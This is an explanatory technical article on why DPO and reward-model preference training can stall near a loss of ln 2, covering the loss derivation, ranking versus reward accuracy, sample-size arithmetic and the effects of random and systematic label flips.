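# Why preference optimization runs stall at chance, and how to find the cause

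## How pairwise preference training works and why it starts at chance

Preference optimization tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. A language model assigns probabilities to text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its first training, on large amounts of text, teaches it to continue a prompt, but not necessarily in the way its developers want. People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer for the model to imitate, so developers collect these judgments and train on them.

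Developers can use the judgments to tune a model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model, a network that scores each response, and then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce higher-scoring responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Practitioners took from May 2023 until about the autumn to find data and settings that worked for DPO, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training. Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 all used some form of it in 2025.

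Both routes use the same loss function, and both start at chance, meaning that the untrained scores rank the better response higher only about half the time. Most runs move away from chance, but in some the loss stays near 0.693 throughout training.

### From preference pairs to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled better (the chosen response) and one worse (the rejected response). Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, gives the minimal example of the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" chosen and "green" rejected. The label may come from a person or, as in most current DPO work, from a stronger model. It shows only which response is better, not by how much, so a pair with one superb answer and one terrible one is labelled the same way as a pair the annotator could barely separate.

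To train on such labels, developers need a rule connecting scores to preferences. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every item a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, only differences matter: adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

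A reward model supplies the scores. It is usually a language model with one extra linear layer, the scoring head, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number. Call the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score the margin, m. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the observed label a probability of σ(m), and maximum likelihood, which looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable, leads to this loss for each pair:

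L = −log σ(m).

All logarithms here are natural. Pairwise preference training is logistic regression with the difference between the two responses' scores as the predictor. If the score were a weighted sum of fixed features, training would be exactly the same as fitting an ordinary logistic regression, without an intercept, to the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. A reward model also learns the features.

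| Margin m | Probability given to the label, σ(m) | Loss, −log σ(m) | Weight in the gradient, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

The loss is asymmetric: compared with a margin of zero, a margin of 2 lowers the loss by 0.57 if it favors the preferred response and raises it by 1.43 if it favors the other. A model that can't distinguish the better response therefore minimizes its average loss by keeping its margins at zero.

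### How DPO replaces the score

DPO keeps this loss but changes where the score comes from. Rafailov and colleagues start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For any reward r, the exact solution gives each response its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one.

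Solving that equation for the reward gives

r = β × [log π(response) − log π_ref(response)] + β log Z,

where π is the best model's probability for the response given the prompt, and π_ref is the reference model's. Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it sums over every possible response. But Z depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels from the difference. What remains is a score that any language model can supply about itself. Putting the model under training in place of the best one, the margin becomes

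m = β × { [log π(chosen) − log π_ref(chosen)] − [log π(rejected) − log π_ref(rejected)] },

and the DPO loss is again −log σ(m). The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so each pair needs four numbers, two from each model.

A DPO score therefore measures how much training has changed the probability of a response. If the probability hasn't changed, the score is zero, whether the response is very likely or very unlikely.

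### Where ln 2 comes from

Rafailov and colleagues start the trained model and the reference from the same weights, and Hugging Face's trainer does so by default when the user supplies no reference. At the first step, then, log π and log π_ref are equal for every response. Both brackets are zero, so m = 0 whatever the value of β, and

L = −log σ(0) = −log(1/2) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The first DPO loss does not depend on the data. Careful, random and fully reversed labels all give the same value, about 0.693, because every pair starts with a margin of zero. Predicting a 50 per cent chance for every pair would give the same loss. If the first loss is well away from 0.693, the reference is usually not a true copy of the starting model.

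Hugging Face's trainer counts a pair as correct only when the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one. If every margin is exactly zero at the first step, no pair counts as correct, so the logged accuracy would be 0 rather than 0.5. Tiny rounding differences between the two models can produce almost any figure in between.

A reward model's loss starts near ln 2 but not exactly there, because its scoring head is usually initialized randomly. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a reproduction of an earlier summarization project, draws the head's weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the network. The first margins are therefore small random numbers, about as likely to favour the rejected response as the chosen one. Their average loss tends to be slightly above ln 2, because a negative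 margin raises the loss more than a positive margin of the same size lowers it. For example, if half the margins were +0.5 and half −0.5, the losses would be 0.474 and 0.974, with a mean of 0.724. A reward model whose loss starts at 0.72 and settles at 0.69 has shrunk its random margins towards zero, and may not have learned anything about the responses.

### What the first update does

Training changes the parameters by following the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each parameter. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the frozen reference contributes nothing to the slope of m. The DPO gradient for one pair is therefore

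∇L = −β × σ(−m) × [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)].

The optimiser steps against the gradient, which raises the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. (An appendix to the original DPO paper prints the weight with its two terms swapped, which would favour the pairs that the model already gets right. The formula in the body of the paper has the correct order.)

The factor β scales the margin. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Since m = 0 at the start, the slope of the loss with respect to the unscaled margin m/β is exactly −β/2, so halving β should halve the first gradient. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, checked this on a four-billion-parameter model with β from 0.0005 to 0.01 and found that the first logged gradient, divided by β, stayed constant to within roughly 2 per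 cent.

The weight σ(−m) approaches 1 for pairs with a large negative margin, which the model ranks wrongly, and 0 for pairs with a large positive margin, which it ranks correctly. At the first DPO step the weight is 1/2 for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also notes, so it does not yet distinguish hard pairs from easy ones.

The remaining factor is the difference between the two log-probability gradients, the only factor in which the responses appear. It has one entry per parameter and gives the direction in which the model must move to separate this chosen response from this rejected one. Swapping the labels would reverse the direction but leave the size of the first step unchanged. In a batch, the optimiser averages these vectors, and those that point in opposite directions cancel. Kruzhilov warns that the gradient norm in a training log is therefore the norm of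 the batch average, which may be far from the norm for a typical pair.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose β = 0.1 and the starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected response −38. The model is then about 55 times as likely to produce the rejected response (exp(4) ≈ 54.6), but the reference model assigns the same log-probabilities, so the margin is zero.

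For a small step of plain gradient descent, Kruzhilov derives the change in the unscaled margin m/β as approximately

η × g² × β × σ(−m),

where η is the learning rate and g is the length of the gradient-difference vector. The length enters twice because a longer vector makes for a longer step, and also makes the margin respond more to each unit of movement. Let η = 0.0002 and g = 250, which is roughly the batch-level figure that Kruzhilov measured at the start of one set of runs. The change is then 0.0002 × 62,500 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.625. Suppose that 0.4 of it comes from a rise in the chosen response's log-probability and 0.225 from a fall in the rejected one's.

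| Quantity | Before | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −42.000 | −41.600 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −38.000 | −38.225 |
| Score, chosen | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Score, rejected | 0 | −0.0225 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Loss | 0.6931 | 0.6624 |
| Weight at the next step | 0.5000 | 0.4844 |

The pair now counts as correct because its margin is positive, but the model is still about 29 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. The split between 0.4 and 0.225 was arbitrary, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. The loss would have fallen just as far if both had dropped, as long as the rejected one dropped by 0.625 more.

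Real runs usually start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually. Rafailov and colleagues raised it from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps, in batches of 64, so training used 9,600 pairs before reaching the full rate. Their optimiser rescales each parameter's step, so their rate is hard to compare with the 0.0002 above. A loss that stays near 0.693 early in such a warm-up is no cause for concern.

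### Training loss, held-out loss and the single epoch

Training loss is the average loss on the pairs the optimiser uses to update the model, and held-out loss is the average loss on pairs kept out of training. The two can diverge because a large network can lower its training loss by memorising individual labels. They can also rank methods in opposite orders. In image-classification experiments in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026), small-batch training ended with the highest training loss of the methods compared and, on two of the three datasets, the lowest test loss.

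During the first epoch, or first pass through the data, the distinction between training and test loss nearly disappears. A standard training loop computes each batch's loss before updating the model on it, so the logged loss comes from a model that has never trained on those pairs. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) states formally that a batch's loss is an unbiased estimate of the test loss if the batch is a fresh draw from the true distribution, given the current weights. A second epoch breaks this condition because the weights already depend on the labels the model is predicting. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) had already described a learner fed non-repeating data as performing gradient descent directly on its generalization error.

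It matters whether a batch is scored before or after the model updates on it. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) found in its experiments that a gradient step changed the loss on its own batch far more than the loss on the rest of the training set or on the test set. Computing a batch's loss just after the update would therefore make the model look better than it is.

According to Lambert, reward models are most commonly trained for one epoch. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, extra epochs quickly overfitted the reward model and made its validation loss clearly worse. *RLBFF* (2025) trained for only one epoch for the same reason. But *CRISP* (2026) trained its reward models for two epochs, and Kruzhilov ran DPO for three or six. When training runs for more than one epoch, only the first epoch's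 training loss can substitute for a held-out loss.

A model may see the same response more than once even in a single epoch. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four responses to each of 25,000 prompts and formed all six possible pairs per prompt. Each response then appears in three pairs, and if those pairs are in different batches, the model has already trained on the response when it reaches the later ones. The InstructGPT team kept each prompt's comparisons together by batching by prompt, with 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons per batch.

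Without those repeats, a first-epoch loss stuck at ln 2 means that the model is failing to predict labels it has not yet seen, though it may still be able to memorise them. If coin flips had decided every label, for example, no model could be expected to beat ln 2 in the first epoch, because any margin would be as likely to favour the rejected response as the chosen one. From the second epoch on, a large enough model could push its training loss well below ln 2 by memorising the same random labels.

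## What counts as learning nothing

Practitioners use "learned nothing" to describe at least four outcomes of a preference run. The training loss may never leave ln 2, or it may fall while the loss on held-out pairs does not. The model may learn to score the pairs correctly but still be more likely to write the rejected responses than the chosen ones. Or it may have learned something, but too little to detect with a few hundred test pairs.

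Two kinds of accuracy help separate these cases. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability. In DPO the two can differ widely, because the margin measures change from the reference model, while ranking accuracy uses only the trained model.

| Situation | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
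|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | Stays at ln 2 | Stays at ln 2 | Near 50% | Stays near the reference model's |
| Fit without generalisation | Falls | At or above ln 2 | Usually near 50% | Little change on held-out pairs |
| Uncorrected rankings | Falls | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Hidden signal | Just below ln 2 | Just below ln 2 | Just above 50% | Little change |

### A loss that stays at ln 2

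In a stall, the loss is still within sampling error of 0.693 after the warm-up. But a DPO loss near 0.693 doesn't always mean that the model has stayed where it was, because β scales the margin. Suppose that training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats relative to the rejected one's, on every pair. (A nat is one unit of natural log-probability, so 5 nats multiply the odds between the two responses by about 148.) The loss then depends entirely on β:

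| β | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0025 | 0.692 |

At β = 0.01, the training log would look like that of a run that had barely started, even though reward accuracy would be 100 per cent. Ranking accuracy would also be 100 per cent if the reference model's errors were all smaller than 5 nats. At β = 0.0005, the lowest value in Kruzhilov's experiments, the same change would be almost invisible in the log. Dividing the average margin by β gives the movement in nats, which makes runs with different β comparable.

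Checking what the logged margin means can prevent an error in this division. The DPO guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells a model-training service, includes a sample log from 8 per cent of the way through a run. The log shows a loss of 0.684, an average chosen reward of 0.0536, an average rejected reward of 0.0322 and a margin of 0.0021. The guide defines the margin as the difference between the two rewards, but that difference is about 0.021, ten times the logged margin. Only the larger figure fits the loss. An average loss can't be lower than the loss at the average margin, and a margin of 0.0021 gives a loss of 0.692, which is above the logged 0.684. The code probably multiplied the margin by β one extra time.

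A flat loss can also come from a model that is moving, but in no useful direction. For small margins,

average loss ≈ ln 2 − (average margin)/2 + (average squared margin)/8.

If the margins are unrelated to the labels, only the last term remains and the loss ends up slightly above ln 2, as it does with a reward model's random starting margins. A loss of exactly 0.693 with almost no spread in the margins therefore means the model has hardly changed on these pairs, while 0.72 with a wide spread means it has changed without learning the preference. Finding the cause in either case takes further controls.

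Logged accuracy is a poor guide at the start of training. Meta's *lora_dpo_single_device.py*, a training script modelled on Hugging Face's trainer, uses the same strict test for a correct pair, so it too would report 0 per cent for an untrained model. Counting ties as correct would give 100 per cent, and counting them as half correct would give 50 per cent.

The script can also split a batch into smaller pieces to save memory. It then sums the loss over all the pieces but computes accuracy from only the last one. If that piece holds four pairs, the logged accuracy can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent.

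### A training loss that falls alone

*Why is my DPO validation loss not decreasing?*, an undated post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a typical example of a model fitting its training data without generalising. Between iterations 6,400 and 12,800, the user's training loss fell from 0.667 to 0.640 while the validation loss rose from 0.704 to 0.711. Both readings come from the first of five epochs, when the model should be seeing each pair for the first time, which casts doubt on memorisation, the most obvious explanation.

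The user's log points to a different explanation. The reference model's log-probability was on average about 38 nats higher for the rejected response on the training pairs, but about 19 nats higher for the chosen response on the validation pairs. The two sets apparently contain different kinds of pairs, so whatever the model learned from one may not apply to the other. The reference model's validation average also rose from 19.2 to 22.4 between the two evaluations. Because that model is frozen, its log-probabilities for a given pair can't change, so the evaluations probably used different pairs, and the small rise in validation loss may be noise.

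A model may have learned something general even if its held-out loss is above ln 2, or about 0.693. If it ranks 55 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, with a margin of 1 on those pairs and −1 on the rest, its average loss is 0.55 × 0.313 + 0.45 × 1.313 = 0.763, well above the chance level. The model has learned a real signal, but its margins are far too large for its accuracy. Shrinking every margin to a fifth of its size would bring the loss down to 0.688 without changing the accuracy.

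A simple check is to multiply all the margins by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on half of the held-out pairs, and then compute the loss on the other half. If the best constant is close to zero, the margins carry little or no usable information about the labels. If it is clearly positive and the loss on the second half is below ln 2, the model has learned something, but its margins are too large.

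### How small a signal can hide

Reward accuracy is a proportion, so its standard error on n independent pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy. For p = 0.5 and n = 500, the standard error is 2.24 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 4.4 points either way. A model that scores 50 per cent on 500 held-out pairs could therefore have a true accuracy of 54 per cent, and one that scores 53 per cent may be at chance. For a single training batch of 64 pairs, the interval is about 12 points either way.

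A separate calculation shows how many pairs an evaluation needs in order to detect a given signal. Write the true accuracy as 0.5 + d. For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect the signal in four evaluations out of five, the usual approximation is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / d².

Telling 52 per cent from 50 takes about 4,900 pairs. Halving d roughly quadruples the number.

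The loss is harder still to read by eye. Suppose that the better response wins each comparison with probability 0.5 + d, and that a model gives it a small margin m every time. The expected loss is then approximately

ln 2 − d × m + m²/8.

The middle term is the gain from being right more often than wrong, and the last is the penalty for confidence. The loss is lowest at a margin of m = 4d, where it is ln 2 − 2d². At twice that margin, the penalty cancels the gain and the loss is back at about ln 2.

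| Chance that the better response wins | Best possible loss | Distance below ln 2 | Held-out pairs needed to detect the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6929 | 0.0002 | 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.6923 | 0.0008 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.6881 | 0.0050 | 780 |
| 60% | 0.6730 | 0.0201 | 190 |
| 75% | 0.5623 | 0.1308 | 30 |

A model that reached a loss of 0.688 on the 55 per cent data would have learned everything there was to learn, but the drop of 0.005 would go unnoticed on a typical loss chart. Flipped labels shrink d, which moves data towards the top of this table. Accuracy is also more sensitive than loss here, because with every margin at its best size, detecting the drop in loss takes about four times as many pairs as detecting above-chance accuracy.

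These figures assume that every pair is equally uncertain, which is the worst case for the loss. If instead one pair in ten has a certain winner and the rest are coin flips, the better response still wins 55 per cent of the time overall. But a model that could tell the clear pairs from the others could lower the loss by 0.069, about fourteen times as much. If accuracy is near 55 per cent and the loss hasn't moved, the signal could be weak in every pair, or the model could be failing to identify the clear ones.

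The sample sizes in the table also assume independent pairs. Six pairs built from four responses to one prompt carry less information than six pairs from six prompts, so an evaluation set built that way needs more pairs than the table lists. Resampling whole prompts rather than single pairs gives a more accurate confidence interval.

An evaluation that finds no signal should therefore report how large a signal it could have missed. A test on 500 pairs can support the claim that accuracy is below about 54 per cent, but not that it is at chance.

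### When the scores improve and the rankings do not

Much of the published evidence that preference training "doesn't learn" concerns ranking accuracy. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested the common belief that preference training makes a model more likely to produce the chosen response than the rejected one. They measured the ranking accuracy of more than a dozen open models on 1,000 random examples from each dataset. Four of the models had already had preference training: Llama 2 7B Chat, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, Zephyr 7B DPO and Gemma 7B IT.

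Those four scored below 60 per cent on most of the datasets. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments collected by the AI company Anthropic, they scored 46 to 47 per cent, or 51 to 53 per cent when the researchers adjusted for response length. On one synthetic dataset, though, they reached 75 to 80 per cent without the adjustment. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order. Guessing would succeed only 4.2 per cent of the time, so the models' scores of 1 to 4 per cent are less bad than they look.

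With 1,000 pairs, a ranking accuracy of 46 per cent is below chance, since the margin of error is only about 3 points either way. This is probably because longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, and the chosen response is usually the longer one. The reference model's own score is therefore the sensible baseline for ranking accuracy. Zephyr, for example, scored 46.2 per cent on HH-RLHF before DPO and 46.5 per cent after it.

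Chen and colleagues also tracked rankings during training. They ran DPO on HH-RLHF with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, and sorted 1,000 training pairs by whether the reference model and the current model ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe most fully, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss DPO had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margins of pairs that were already ranked correctly.

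Their main theorem gives the loss that a pair must reach before its ranking is correct. Let c be the size of the reference model's error, the rejected response's log-probability minus the chosen one's. The trained model ranks the pair correctly once it has closed that gap, which happens when the margin reaches βc. The ranking is therefore correct exactly when

loss ≤ −log σ(βc).

With β = 0.1, the loss on a pair with an error of 10 nats has to fall to 0.313. The pair worked through earlier, with log-probabilities of −42 and −38, has an error of 4 nats, so its loss has to fall to 0.513. For an error of 50 nats, the loss has to fall to 0.007. The largest error in the paper's list of hard examples is 458 nats, on a pair whose chosen response is a long paragraph of advice about VPN services and whose rejected response is "You're welcome."

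Depending on β, these thresholds can make the task look harder or easier than it is. At β = 0.01, correcting the same 10-nat error requires lowering the loss only to 0.644. The model still has to move by 10 nats, so c is a better guide to difficulty than the loss.

Later researchers have accepted the observation but disputed its explanation. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) still lists difficulty in correcting wrong rankings among DPO's known limitations. Chen and colleagues had attributed most of the problem to training that ends far from the optimum. On one dataset, they measured ranking accuracies of 40 to 42 per cent for the four tuned models, and calculated that perfect optimisation would give 93 to 99 per cent (the median over a range of β). The calculated accuracies are probably too high, because their method turned a unanimous vote by four raters into odds of about 1,000 to 1.

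*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that even the optimal model often keeps the reference model's wrong rankings. In the theory behind DPO, the optimal model's log-ratio for a pair is the reference model's log-ratio plus a correction, the true reward difference divided by β. If the reference model favours the rejected response by more than this correction, the optimal model still favours it too. The paper found this in 45.5 per cent of pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct with β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the average correction was only 0.2.

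That result depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. A correction of 0.2 nats at β = 0.1 implies a reward difference of 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model the better response would be preferred only 50.5 per cent of the time. If real preferences are clearer than that, the optimum corrects more rankings than Yang and colleagues estimate. The two papers use the same formula but assume very different preference strengths, and the true figure is probably between theirs.

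Poor ranking accuracy doesn't stop DPO from improving a model's answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, DPO raised the starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.2 to 24.6 per cent. In this benchmark, another language model judges answers against a baseline's. Chen and colleagues found that win rate and ranking accuracy rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. Reward accuracy can also be well above chance. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports 71 per cent on UltraFeedback test pairs for one variant of DPO.

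In Chen and colleagues' runs, unlike a run stalled at ln 2, the loss fell and the margins grew, so the optimiser was working and the labels contained something to learn. Cho, one of the paper's co-authors, explains in the blog post *Continued musing on DPO* why the rankings could still stay wrong. On a pair that the reference model gets wrong, the new model can lower the loss by favouring the chosen response more than the reference did, even if it still prefers the rejected one.

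Cho then suggests that a model initialised from the reference would learn very little, because its loss starts near zero. This is true of the simplified hinge loss in the post, which starts at exactly zero and so gives no gradient. But the standard DPO loss starts at ln 2 and initially gives wrongly ranked pairs the same weight as the rest.

Weak gradients, which Yang and colleagues blame for the uncorrected rankings, can explain why DPO leaves large errors uncorrected but not why it leaves milder ones. At β = 0.1, the gradient weight on a pair with a 50-nat error has fallen to 0.007 by the time its ranking is about to flip. With a 10-nat error, the weight is still 0.27 at that point, more than half its starting value.

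## Label noise

Many preference labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports published error rates of roughly 20 to 40 per cent, measured as disagreement with a reference judgment, for labels from crowd workers, reward models and other language models. The true rates are less certain because the reference judgments contain errors too.

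Whether errors on this scale can hold the loss at ln 2 depends on how they arise:

- **Random flips.** Every label has the same chance e of coming out reversed, whatever the pair. Misclicks are an example.
- **Closeness flips.** Reversals become likelier as the two responses get closer in quality.
- **Systematic flips.** Reversals depend on some feature of the responses, such as length, so annotators repeat the same mistake.
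- **Labels without a preference.** The annotator has no view, but the form demands an answer.

### How random flips weaken the signal

Let p be the probability that a careful annotator would prefer response A to response B. A noisy label can favour A in two ways: the annotator prefers A and no flip happens, or the annotator prefers B and a flip does. The probability q that the label favours A is therefore

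q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p + (1 − 2p)e.

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p − 1/2).

Random flips multiply the preference's distance from 50 per cent by 1 − 2e. When e is below 0.5, this factor is positive, so the response that would win most careful comparisons still wins most noisy ones. At e = 0.5 the factor is zero and the labels are coin flips. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding result for DPO. With flips below 50 per cent, the model that minimises the expected loss gives A a probability of q instead of p, so it is less confident but still prefers the same response.

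Flips also put a floor under the loss. No model can get its expected loss below the entropy of the labels,

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

If preferences are otherwise certain, so that p = 1 for the better response, the floor depends only on e:

| Flip rate e | Best margin | Best loss | Best accuracy on noisy labels | Data needed, 1/(1 − 2e)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.325 | 90% | 1.6 times |
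| 20% | 1.39 | 0.500 | 80% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.611 | 70% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.673 | 60% | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.20 | 0.688 | 55% | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.04 | 0.6929 | 51% | 2,500 times |

At e = 0.4, even a perfect model can reach a loss only 0.020 below chance, and it matches only 60 per cent of the noisy labels. The same model could score close to 100 per cent on clean labels, because any positive margin counts as correct, whether it is 0.41 or 4. More generally, a model with clean accuracy a scores 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(a − 0.5) on held-out labels with random flips. At e = 0.4, a measured accuracy of 55 per cent therefore corresponds to a clean accuracy of 75 per cent.

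The last column of the table follows from the first DPO update, where flipping a label reverses the pair's gradient. The average gradient is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the individual gradients stay as large as before. Averaging over n pairs divides their random scatter by √n, so restoring the original ratio of signal to scatter takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs.

This is only a rough guide when preferences are certain, because clean labels then have no randomness. One clean label is enough to identify the better of two responses, whereas at an error rate of e = 0.4, a majority vote needs about 65 independent labels to be right 95 per cent of the time.

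### Errors that follow a pattern

The Bradley-Terry model already includes closeness flips, since the worse response becomes more likely to win as the score gap narrows. Gao and colleagues produce more of them by dividing the gap by a temperature γ, so that the better response wins with probability σ(gap/γ). With γ = 4, it wins 62 per cent of comparisons at a gap of 2, but only 51 per cent at a gap of 0.2. At any finite γ, the better response is still more likely to win, and labels are most reliable for pairs with large gaps. At the same overall flip rate, closeness flips therefore allow a lower loss than random ones.

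Systematic flips can reverse a preference even when most labels are right. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, allow a different flip rate in each direction:

q = (1 − e_A)p + e_B(1 − p),

where e_A is the chance of a flip when A is truly preferred and e_B the chance when B is. Suppose that annotators overrate long answers. They reverse 60 per cent of the comparisons that the shorter response should win and 10 per cent of those that the longer one should win. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, 65 per cent of all labels are correct. But the longer response wins most comparisons of both kinds, so the best-fitting model always prefers it and picks the truly better response only half the time. Its loss could still fall to 0.50. The run would look healthy in the training log, although it had learned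 almost nothing of what the developers wanted.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, tested flips of this kind. They scored each training pair with a randomly initialised rule, based on features such as response length, and reversed the labels of the pairs that scored highest. They then trained a one-billion-parameter model with DPO and measured its reward accuracy on clean test pairs:

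| Share of training labels flipped | HH_Golden | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 68.2% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 61.8% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 55.4% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 51.9% |

On HH_Golden, a dataset with large gaps between chosen and rejected responses, accuracy stays within a few points of the share of unflipped labels. This would happen if the model learned the flipping rule and applied it to the test pairs. If the flips had been random, there would have been no rule to learn, and accuracy could in principle have stayed near 99 per cent.

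Xu and colleagues' remedy, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair and puts it into the formula for q. With 40 per cent of pairs flipped, its accuracy was 98.8 per cent on HH_Golden and 70.8 per cent on UltraFeedback. The test suited FA-DPO because the flips came from the same type of rule that it fits, although it could use only the length features. It also needed an initial training phase before training alternated between the two models. With 20 per cent of pairs flipped, accuracy on HH_Golden was 97 to 99 per cent with that phase and 77 to 85 per cent without it.

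### Is preference training sensitive to flips?

Gao and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth, which let them set the flip rate exactly. For each prompt, they generated eight responses with a 770-million-parameter language model and grouped them into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the reward model, added random flips, closeness flips or random errors in the scores, and trained with DPO at β = 0.5. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model scored the tuned model's response higher than the starting model's.

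In both summarisation and helpful dialogue, the tuned model still won more than half the time with 45 per cent of the labels flipped. At 50 per cent, it won less than half the time. Training on random labels still changes the model, but in no consistent direction, and a random change to a working model is more likely to hurt than to help.

Below 30 per cent noise, flipping another 10 per cent of the labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points, but above 40 per cent noise it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Later papers often quote the 30-point figure without mentioning that it applies only above 40 per cent noise. The formula for q predicts that the effect will grow with noise. Going from 0 to 10 per cent flips removes a fifth of the clean signal, while going from 40 to 50 per cent removes all that is left.

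Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, calling preference datasets "extremely noise invariant". They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets. With 30 per cent of labels flipped at random, the models kept between 78.9 and 95.4 per cent of their peak accuracy.

These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy is 70 per cent, 78.9 per cent of that peak is about 55 per cent, so the model has lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. At 95 per cent of the peak, the loss is small by either measure.

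The rule for data gives a rough check on these results. With 30 per cent of its labels flipped, a dataset is only as useful as a clean one about a sixth the size, which is equivalent to halving the data 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, a set of safety judgments, Shen and colleagues found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4 to 4.7 per cent on average, depending on the model. The flips should therefore lower accuracy by about 6 to 12 per cent, and the measured losses were 6 to 15 per cent of peak accuracy. Reward models probably tolerate flips partly because extra data improves them so little.

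Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the difference between accuracy and win rate. Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, which random flips don't change on average. Shen and colleagues saw the predicted shrinkage directly, with their models' probabilities clustering around 0.5 without reversing. But win rate depends on what the model writes, and therefore on how far training has moved it. Suppose careful annotators prefer one response 90 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent flips, the optimal margin falls from 2.20 to 0.66, and at β = 0.5 the change in relative log-probability falls from 4.4 nats to 1.3. Accuracy on this pair is unchanged, but training does much less to change what the model writes.

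Either accuracy or win rate can drop sharply without a similar drop in the other. In Xu and colleagues' runs on HH_Golden, systematically flipping 10 per cent of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by only 5 points but cut its win rate from 87 to 34 per cent. On UltraFeedback, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped, accuracy fell almost to chance but the win rate was still 64 per cent.

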